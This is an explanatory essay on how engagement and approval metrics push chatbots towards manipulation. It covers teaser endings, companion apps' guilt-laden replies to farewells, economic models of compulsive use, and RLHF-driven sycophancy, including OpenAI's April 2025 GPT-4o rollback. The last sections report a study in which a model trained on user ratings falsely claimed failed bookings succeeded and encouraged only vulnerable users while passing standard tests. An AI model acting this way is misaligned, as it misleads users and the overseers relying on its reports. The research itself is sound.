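In 2025 users began to notice chatbots ending their answers with enticements to keep chatting. Lila Shroff, a writer for *The Atlantic*, called this "chatbait" in an article summarised in Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025). When she asked ChatGPT about headaches, it made a series of offers, each promising faster relief than the last, including a "1-minute migraine hack". It also offered her playlist links that it couldn't supply. She found that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude used chatbait less. Characters on Instagram messaged her unprompted with lines such as "Miss me?", and a single reply would presumably make that day count towards Meta's breadth measure.

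This was one journalist's experience, so it can't show how common teasing was, but OpenAI later acknowledged the habit. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, one of ChatGPT's models, on 16 March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". It published no figures on how often the model had used such phrases or on whether people sent fewer messages after the change.

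Many follow-up questions are helpful, and an assistant that never asked any would often answer the wrong question. The invented examples below pair a useful ending with a manipulative one.

| What the user has done | Useful ending | Manipulative ending |
|---|---|---|
| Asked how to treat a headache | "Did it come on suddenly? If so, get medical help now." | "Want a trick that works even faster than these?" |
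| Asked for a cover letter | "Is this for the junior post or the senior one? I'd change the second paragraph." | "Recruiters secretly look for three words. Shall I tell you?" |
| Asked for a week of dinners | "I can turn this into a shopping list." | "You'll never guess which of these is ruining your sleep." |
| Said goodnight | "Sleep well. Your reminder to ring your sister is set for ten." | "Before you go, there's something I've been meaning to tell you." |

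The questions about the headache and the cover letter are useful because the answers would change the advice. With the shopping list, the assistant isn't asking for information, but it says exactly what the user would get, so she can judge whether she wants it. With the manipulative endings, the user has to send another message to find out what the assistant is offering. The assistant should have put any faster headache remedy first and included the three words in the letter if they mattered.

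The wording of an offer isn't enough to show which kind it is. "If you want" is on OpenAI's list of teasers, but "If you want, I can list the side effects" is a reasonable way to keep an answer short, because it tells the user what the assistant has left out. A hook can also be worded like a sincere offer but contain nothing of substance, as with the playlist links.

An engagement count doesn't distinguish an answer to a clarifying question ("Yes, it came on suddenly") from the acceptance of an offer ("Yes, tell me the trick"), since each is one message. Thumbs-ups may even wrongly favour the offer, because Meta's users tended not to give them to clarifying questions. A company could learn more by checking whether people who accepted an offer got something they used, or by asking them afterwards whether it was worth another message.

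Kevin Systrom, a co-founder of Instagram, has complained that AI companies try to "juice engagement", and that a chatbot adds a little question to each answer "to see if it can get yet another question out of me". OpenAI has replied to such criticism that it aims to be helpful. The release notes don't support either claim about motive. OpenAI may have found in tests that teasers increased use, or the model may have picked up the style from websites full of teaser headlines or from raters who liked answers that ended with an offer.

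### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. A farewell shows that the user wants to leave, so the chatbot can try to change her mind before she does.

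The researchers tested six companion apps to see how they use that opening. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with each chatbot and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies per app, and two of them coded the replies for emotional manipulation.

| App | Manipulative replies to 200 farewells |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
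| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Across the first five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the farewell. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, had no manipulative replies.

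A model wrote the users' messages, so these figures measure how the apps respond to a typical farewell, not how often real users get such replies. The results for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI also depend on which of the popular characters shown on screen the researchers picked. The conversations were too short to show whether the chatbots plead more with people they have talked to for months.

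An experiment then tested whether these tactics work. The researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant sent a farewell and got one of six replies, assigned at random. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

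| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "…before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says "you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
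| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a neutral goodbye did. The curiosity hook worked best by a wide margin, drawing about 16 times as many messages as the neutral goodbye. That ratio is so large mainly because almost nobody wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. The hook added between three and four messages and a little under a minute and a half of extra time.

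To explain the effect, the researchers asked people what they had felt on reading the reply. Curiosity accounted for much of the hook's effect, anger for some of the extra messages after every tactic, and enjoyment for none of them. In a repeat with 1,160 people, those who got the hook were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye (about 68 against 51 out of 100), but no more likely to expect that continuing would be fun. The effect was just as large after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. However, the researchers asked about expected enjoyment and didn't ask participants afterwards whether they regretted the extra minute.

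The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant sent at least one more message after the chatbot's reply. Three-quarters of these participants said again that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. After the chatbot described grabbing an arm, one participant suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST". Others answered "weirdo..." or "You can't stop me".

Each of these messages would add to depth, and would also count as a success under Meta's continuation signal if it came within ten minutes. A predictor trained on that signal in a companion app could therefore learn to score clinging replies highly, without anyone at the company having chosen them. It is unknown whether this has happened in any of the six apps.

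Participants were paid for their time, and some may have stayed because they thought the researchers wanted a longer chat. Most real users can ignore a message without seeming rude to a researcher. The effect could well be smaller outside the experiment, but random assignment makes it hard to doubt that the replies caused the difference.

The ratings in the last column suggest which tactics a company would be likely to keep. People who read the needy and coercive replies were much more inclined to leave the app and warn others about it. The curiosity hook did no worse than a neutral goodbye on either count, although people recognised it as more manipulative. The comparison makes the hook look slightly better than it should, because the neutral reply in that experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now". Still, the hook would beat the alternatives in an A/B test, and the company might never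 get complaints or cancellations that gave it a reason to remove the hook.

### Dark patterns and the question of intent

A dark pattern is a design feature that tricks or pressures people into acting against their own interests, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, lists 37 dark patterns that could occur in chatbots, in five groups. Joshi et al. collected patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, kept those relevant to chatbots, and looked for examples in current products.

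The group most closely related to engagement covers ways of keeping people in a conversation longer than they intended, including drawn-out endings, game-like rewards and unpredictable behaviour. Another covers false emotional connection, such as simulated vulnerability or a companion that acts as if it can't bear the user leaving. The remaining groups cover the collection of personal data, misleading claims about what a chatbot is or knows, and pressure to spend money. The groups can reinforce one another, since a user who feels close to a character may tell it more and pay more to keep it.

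A list like this is useful for checking a product, but it isn't evidence of harm. Joshi and colleagues describe how each pattern could appear and might affect users, but they don't measure how common the patterns are or their effects. They also accept that people may welcome some of the features. A character's line about having missed you is manipulative if it is meant to stop you from leaving, but it is part of the fun if you asked for a romantic story.

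Joshi and colleagues classify patterns by their effect on the user, whether or not anyone intended them. That makes sense for chatbots because developers don't write each reply, whereas somebody had to decide to hide a website's cancel button. A chatbot's plea to stay might come from the developer's instructions, from training on what kept earlier users talking, or from novels and role play in which characters beg each other not to go. De Freitas and colleagues leave open which of these explains the replies they collected, and whether the apps' designers know about them.

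Pleading could become more common in a chat model's replies without being rewarded, as emojis did in Meta's work. The team wanted fewer emojis, so they removed them before the reward model scored the replies. The average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply during training, because the chat model was copying the style of the conversations it was given.

The differences between apps suggest that companies still have some control. Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200, which shows that a companion app can say goodbye without pleading, but it differs from the others in so many ways that its business model may not be the reason. Chai had published its method for training chatbots to retain users, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that used these tactics, which makes it harder to blame engagement optimisation alone. But Chai may have changed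 its methods by 2025, and the other companies may have optimised harder without publishing anything.

Meta's account shows that the company meant to increase use, but not that it meant to manipulate anyone. There is no proof that OpenAI's teasers or the companion apps' farewells were even meant to increase use. Internal documents could settle the matter, especially the instructions given to the model and to annotators, and any tests that compared versions with and without the phrases. If a company found such a pattern, saw that removing it would reduce the number of messages, and kept it for that reason, it would be using the pattern deliberately, whatever its origin.

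## Why longer use can mean less value

A company can lengthen conversations without wanting to manipulate anyone, because it may sincerely take longer use as a sign that people like the product. On this reasoning, people choose what benefits them and the time they spend reflects what they choose, so a change that increases that time has made them better off.

### The case for trusting what people do

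Economists have long inferred what benefits people from what they choose. Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), splits this reasoning into three premises: each person is the best judge of their own well-being, their judgements follow from stable and consistent preferences, and those preferences guide their choices. With these premises, an economist can answer a question that people might otherwise argue about forever, such as whether a woman is better off with a salad or a sandwich, by asking which she would choose.

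Bernheim gives two reasons for deferring to Dana. It is her life, and only she knows how her experiences feel. Someone who thinks she wastes an hour a night on her assistant would have to explain how they can judge that hour better than she can.

People who keep using a product probably get something from it, because a product that gives people nothing should eventually lose them. Dana has had hundreds of nights to find out whether her assistant is worth the time, and she could switch to a rival in a minute. But a company that picks the version with longer sessions also assumes that people who already benefit would benefit more from staying longer.

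### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show mathematically how longer use can mean less value to users. They compare the company behind a product to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. The company in their model makes mistakes even though it wants only to make its users happy.

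Each user in the model has two selves, much like psychologists' distinction between wanting and liking. The impulsive self reacts to whatever the user has just seen. Each item hooks it with probability p, and the user then goes straight on to the next. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and whether to stay whenever the impulsive self isn't hooked. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Items are worth v on average until it loses interest, and nothing after that. Each item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere.

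A session therefore has two parts. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one wastes W. Adding the two parts gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

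If expected utility is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8. The user wants five items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more compulsive and nothing else changes.

| p | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
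| 0.714 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | None, as the user stays away | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.75, a visit would include three unwanted items on average and leave the user 0.5 worse off, so she doesn't visit. If a company raised p gradually, its sessions would grow by half and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the average session is always longest when the user gets no benefit at all. They suggest this may be why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

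The argument that people leave when they gain nothing holds in this model, since nobody visits at an expected loss. But the company can still use up the whole 2.5 before anyone leaves.

### What session length can't reveal

Suppose the company starts with p at zero and tests two new versions. One holds people's interest better, which raises q from 0.8 to 0.833. The other is no more interesting but hooks the impulsive self half the time. Both lengthen the average session from five items to six, so an A/B test on session length would score them equally. But utility rises to 3 with the more interesting version and falls to 1.5 with the more compulsive one. Testing on more users wouldn't help, because it would only measure average session length more precisely.

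More compulsive content is often more enjoyable too, so it isn't always bad for people. Suppose that v rises by 0.08 whenever p rises by 0.1. Utility then climbs from 2.5 to 3.5 as p goes from zero to 0.5. Beyond that point, sessions keep growing but utility falls, reaching zero when sessions are almost 11 items long. The company would be right to lengthen sessions at first, but it couldn't tell from its session data when it had gone too far.

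The number of users is more informative than how long they stay. As a product gets worse, the people with the best alternatives leave first. Longer sessions among fewer users therefore suggest compulsion, while a rise in both suggests a better product. By this test, most releases of Meta's character model look good, because they raised both the number of users and how much they used it. The test is less reliable when people return out of habit or because of a notification.

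A company could also ask people how satisfied they are after each session, but comparing long sessions with short ones can mislead. At p = 0.5 in the example, Kleinberg and colleagues' formula gives an average utility of about 0.45 for sessions of three items and 2.6 for sessions of ten, because most of the long sessions come from real interest. A company might conclude that longer is better, although making the content compulsive had reduced its average user's utility by 1.0. To detect that loss, it would have to compare satisfaction between users randomly assigned to different versions, as researchers have done with social media feeds.

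Session length is a fair guide to utility when none of the available content is very compulsive and every item is worth about the same. Even then, Kleinberg and colleagues prove only a loose guarantee. If p never exceeds 0.05 and v stays within 0.05 of 1.5, choosing the longest sessions could still reduce the example user's utility of 2.5 by up to about 0.6.

### Ten turns for a two-turn job

Sessions can also get longer because each item gives users less value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the version with the longest sessions isn't the best for users, it must either be more compulsive or hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. Their example is a long series of instructional videos on something one short video could explain.

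An assistant can do the same. Suppose someone wants to turn a messy list of expenses into a table. The finished table is worth 12 to her, and each turn of the conversation takes time worth 1. If the assistant asks one question and then produces the table, the conversation takes two turns and she gains 10. If it asks about the currency, then the date format, then the headings, and takes ten turns, she gains 2, so engagement is five times as high but she loses four-fifths of the benefit. In the model, v falls from 6 to 1.2 per turn and q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while p is zero in both cases.

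This loss can affect users with strong willpower too. If a user needs ten turns to get a table, she is right to continue at every turn, because the table is still worth more to her than the effort of the remaining turns. She wouldn't call herself addicted, and a time limit would only stop her from getting the table. She would switch if she knew that a rival product needed two turns, but if she has never seen the job done faster, she may assume that the job itself is difficult. A company that charges a flat fee has a better reason to fix the problem, since it pays for the eight extra turns.

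Long conversations suit some people. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) contrasts a student, who may gain from a long lesson, with an engineer who wants a quick answer from the same chatbot. Shirali then asks whether the engineer could teach an engagement-driven system to be brief. In this model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage and her impulsive self determines for how long. If the engineer stays for ten turns with the slow style and four with the quick one, the quick style produces more engagement only if she refuses the slow one more than 60% of the time.

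Each time she refuses, she gives up an answer she could have used that day, so refusing is worthwhile only if she cares enough about later conversations. Users who look less far ahead end up adapting to the system instead. Shirali proves that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look. Shirali favours the system by assuming it knows how each type of user behaves, and doesn't test the model on real users. But the model counters the suggestion that people who dislike long conversations can simply train their assistant to keep them short.

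### How much use people would rather avoid

People who always do what they think best have no use for a tool that restricts what they do. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes an experiment that offered people such a tool. About 2,000 American adults took part in the spring and summer of 2020, and they installed an app that recorded their phone use. They averaged a total of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the researchers studied as a group.

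A random 60% of participants could also set daily time limits for the apps on their phones. Changes took effect the next day, and most people who reached a limit either had to wait before extending it or couldn't extend it at all. Although the researchers didn't pay anyone to set limits, 89% set one that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the weeks after the final survey. The limits cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although about half of that time moved to other apps on the phone. After three weeks with the limits, people would give up $4.20 on average to keep them for another three.

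Separately, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three. So part of people's use comes from habit. Participants predicted that the effect would last, but they barely acted on it. They learned about the bonus three weeks before it began, and cutting back at once would have weakened the habit and made the bonus easier to earn, but they cut only about 5 minutes a day in that time.

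Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the 22-minute effect measured for the limits because, in their model, giving in today strengthens tomorrow's habit. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade, so the measured effect is more reliable. That effect might have been smaller if the surveys hadn't guided people through choosing limits to match their ideal use. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, although weighting the sample to resemble American adults raised the 31% estimate.

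Participants also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief about the same experiment (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

The brief estimates the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. Estimates of the consumer surplus from individual platforms run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a product and still gain a lot from it. Forty-eight minutes a day for three weeks is almost 17 hours, which puts the loss at less than 30 cents an hour. Unwanted use does much more harm in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where an unwanted item is worth nothing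 and wastes the full value of the user's time. If the dollar estimate is roughly right, most unwanted minutes are only slightly worse than whatever would have replaced them. However, the estimate leaves out any harm that people don't notice.

The effects on well-being were also modest. Both the limits and the bonus reduced signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of phone use. The bonus raised overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. It had no clear effect on happiness or anxiety.

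None of the six apps was a chatbot, and the idea of an impulsive self fits a feed better than a conversation. A video can start by itself, whereas someone talking to an assistant has a moment to reconsider while writing the next message. Still, a chatbot can evidently hook people who have to type. If we treat the messages people sent after saying goodbye in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment as the unwanted items in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the averages of 0.23 messages after a neutral reply and 3.6 after the curiosity hook put p at about 0.19 and 0.78. The match is rough, because some of the messages only repeated the goodbye.

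### Why people may stay at a loss

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users can accurately predict how much they will gain from a visit. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment underestimated their future use by about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. An error of that size matters only near the break-even point. If p is 0.73 in the earlier example, the average session lasts 7.7 items and leaves the user 0.2 worse off. She expects a session 4% shorter and a gain of 0.1, so she opens the app.

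People usually leave a product when they gain nothing from it, but habit could keep them longer, as could a product market trap like the one among TikTok's student users. These exceptions are most likely for products that are habit-forming or social.

### Which self should count?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. If Dana's wish to stop after half an hour counts for no more than her wish at midnight to carry on, the extra time in their model isn't a loss.

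Bernheim objects to a general rule of favouring the reflective self. He argues that one could equally say that happiness lies in living for the moment and that people think too much when they plan. He points out that people on their deathbeds are more likely to regret working too hard than working too little, and he wonders whether economists who side with the long-term planner are successful workaholics who think everyone should be like them. He makes an exception for drug addiction, where there is separate evidence that something has gone wrong in the brain, but he doesn't think this justifies favouring the plan wherever people's plans and actions differ.

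In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that people have a consistent reflective self. They argue that economists who correct people's choices for error imagine a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists. Slow, deliberate thinking probably evolved to support faster processes, so it may not produce a complete set of preferences of its own. They cite an experiment in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch. Both groups were planning ahead, so planning ahead didn't produce one true preference. Dana's answer about how much she wants to use her assistant might likewise depend on the time of day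 she is asked.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that economists can correct preferences without assuming an inner agent. They need only structural rationality, which philosophers usually understand as consistency among a person's attitudes. This avoids the dubious psychology, but Dana could become consistent either by talking to her assistant less or by giving up her wish to talk to it less.

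The behaviour of people with time limits is better evidence for the reflective self than a single survey answer. They could loosen or remove their limits on any day, with the change taking effect the next day, yet only about 4% opted out of the feature for good. Most kept limits for weeks after experiencing them, which is close to a considered preference. This supports the reflective self for those people and the apps they limited, but not for participants who were content with their use.

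Bernheim's own proposal avoids choosing between selves. He would disregard choices that rest on a misunderstanding, such as staying to hear a secret that the chatbot doesn't have. Among well-informed choices, he would call one option clearly better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Suppose Dana, knowing what each would be like, chooses half an hour of conversation when she plans her week and an hour when she is in bed, and never any other length. An assistant that draws her into two hours has made her worse off by either standard. If it lengthens her conversations from half an hour to an hour, Bernheim's proposal can't establish whether it has helped or harmed her.

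## Momentary approval and sycophancy

A company can ask Dana to rate a reply instead of guessing from the length of her conversations whether she likes them. Momentary approval can be a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers, and it can come from a user or a paid rater. It shows that the rater liked something about the reply, whereas an extra message may be a complaint. But it isn't yet a considered preference, because the rater hasn't experienced the reply's consequences.

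Suppose Dana has quarrelled with her sister and asks an AI assistant whether to skip the sister's birthday party. The assistant tells her she is right to stay away for her own peace of mind, and she clicks the thumbs-up. A month later she may wish it had told her to go, but the company still counts her click as a success.

### How a slight bias becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training on human ratings can make a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user wrongly says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees over one that corrects the mistake. Some may share the user's belief, and others may find agreement kinder.

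A reward model trained on these choices has to reproduce the 60%. Under the standard formula, it does so by scoring the agreeing reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The developers then train the chat model towards higher scores. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies get one score and all corrections another,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × score gap)

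β measures how strongly the training favours high scores over keeping the model close to its earlier version. If the model agreed with the false claim 20% of the time before training, the formula gives these results.

| Strength of training (β) | Chance that the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The raters were only slightly biased, but strong training makes the model agree almost every time. The risk is much lower for a model that is already confident in the facts. If it agreed in only 1 of 1,000 replies before training, it would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 5.

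To see whether real reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies to a question and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of replies on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and fell on the rest. The same training can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on the question.

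Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because a mistaken user will tend to believe the same mistake that the reply makes. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, users' thumbs-ups are riskier than ratings by outsiders.

### How much people favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed ratings that Anthropic had collected for training and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply a rater preferred. Raters also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal.

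More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreeable replies is weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected replies in three collections of ratings. In the Anthropic collection, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In the remaining pairs, the two were equally agreeable. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. The third collection, Community Alignment, which gathered ratings in five countries to study differences in values, showed almost no preference.

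Much of this preference was also justified, because raters often favoured agreement when the user was right. But when users made unsound moral claims or misjudged a conflict with someone, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. That fits the conjecture about people rating answers to their own questions, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

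Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters like flattery and models learn it. But a weak preference can still have a large effect. Excluding ties, raters in the first two collections chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time, almost the same rate as in the Great Wall example. A model trained mostly on cases where agreement was right could also learn to agree in general.

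Replacing human raters with AI may not solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. For social harmony, it wrote that the grader should reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained for 1,000 steps on 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

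### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By April 2025, ChatGPT's product team was closely tracking how many people came back each day or week. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the team chose its next update to GPT-4o. Engineers built many candidates and ran A/B tests on the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

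OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had changed how it used feedback, memory and recent data in training, and had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how an extra signal can do that. Suppose an honest reply scores 2.0 on the main signal and a flattering one 1.5, so training favours honesty. On the thumbs signal, the honest reply scores 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. Once the developers add the two signals, the flattering reply wins by 2.4 to 2.3, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

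Before each launch, OpenAI staff also talk to the new model at length, which they call a "vibe check". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts agree that OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, and that it released the model after its other tests looked good and users in the A/B test liked it.

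The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later said that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

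OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI was more cautious and said several changes that had each looked good separately may have combined to cause it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. None of these accounts mentions retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the clearest way to find the cause.

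The A/B test was probably accurate. People who tried HH liked it more and came back more often, so approval and engagement both supported the release, and only the staff's judgement went against it. The public complaints don't prove that most users disliked HH, since they came from the most vocal users. But OpenAI decided it had been wrong to put the test results first. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good.

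Going back to the previous version didn't remove the sycophancy. That version, called GG, dated from late March, and Sam Altman said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

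### Advice about other people

Flattery is harder to recognise in advice about a quarrel, where the user has told only one side, than in comments about a café. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They report that the models did this 49% more often than people. The figure appears to be in percentage points, because one of the three comparisons had a human rate of zero, and a relative increase from zero cannot be calculated.

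That comparison used 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone described a conflict and the community decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In another test, the models responded to 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. They endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that clearly took a side. A typical model clearly took a side on 1,432 of the statements, so clear endorsements made up about a tenth of its replies.

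Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four conflicts from Reddit, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the effect of the endorsing version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

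| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, labelled human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they were | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

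Participants also trusted the endorsing version more, by 6% to 9% in the first and third experiments. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Tone made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. People rated a reply lower when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

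The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of endorsement from the effect of criticism. The critical version may have pushed some participants to apologise. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, and some people who felt more certain that they were right may have been right. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and didn't check whether anyone later made up with the other person. The experiments do show that people gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologise, including in conflicts where outsiders had judged them to be in the wrong. A company that trained a model on those ratings would reward that advice.

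### Learning whom to manipulate

A model could also learn to flatter only the users who reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models. In each round, the model talked to the users, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

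In one setting, users told the model that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and rated it well if it encouraged them. The model had been safety-trained, but it was encouraging them within a few rounds. In another, the model was supposed to book tickets, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings to replies that mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

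The researchers then changed the first setting so that only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to use the users' background descriptions to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice, which is the best way to get approval from both groups. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model, because nothing in the tests resembled the vulnerable users.

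Countermeasures worked only partly. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but instead tried to discourage people from taking their trips, for instance by questioning the weather in New York.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The descriptions of the vulnerable users also hinted that they were gullible, although the effect remained without those hints. The experiment shows that a model can get good average ratings and clean test results while seriously harming a few users. It doesn't show that any company's model has learned to do this.

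### Sycophancy in 2026 models

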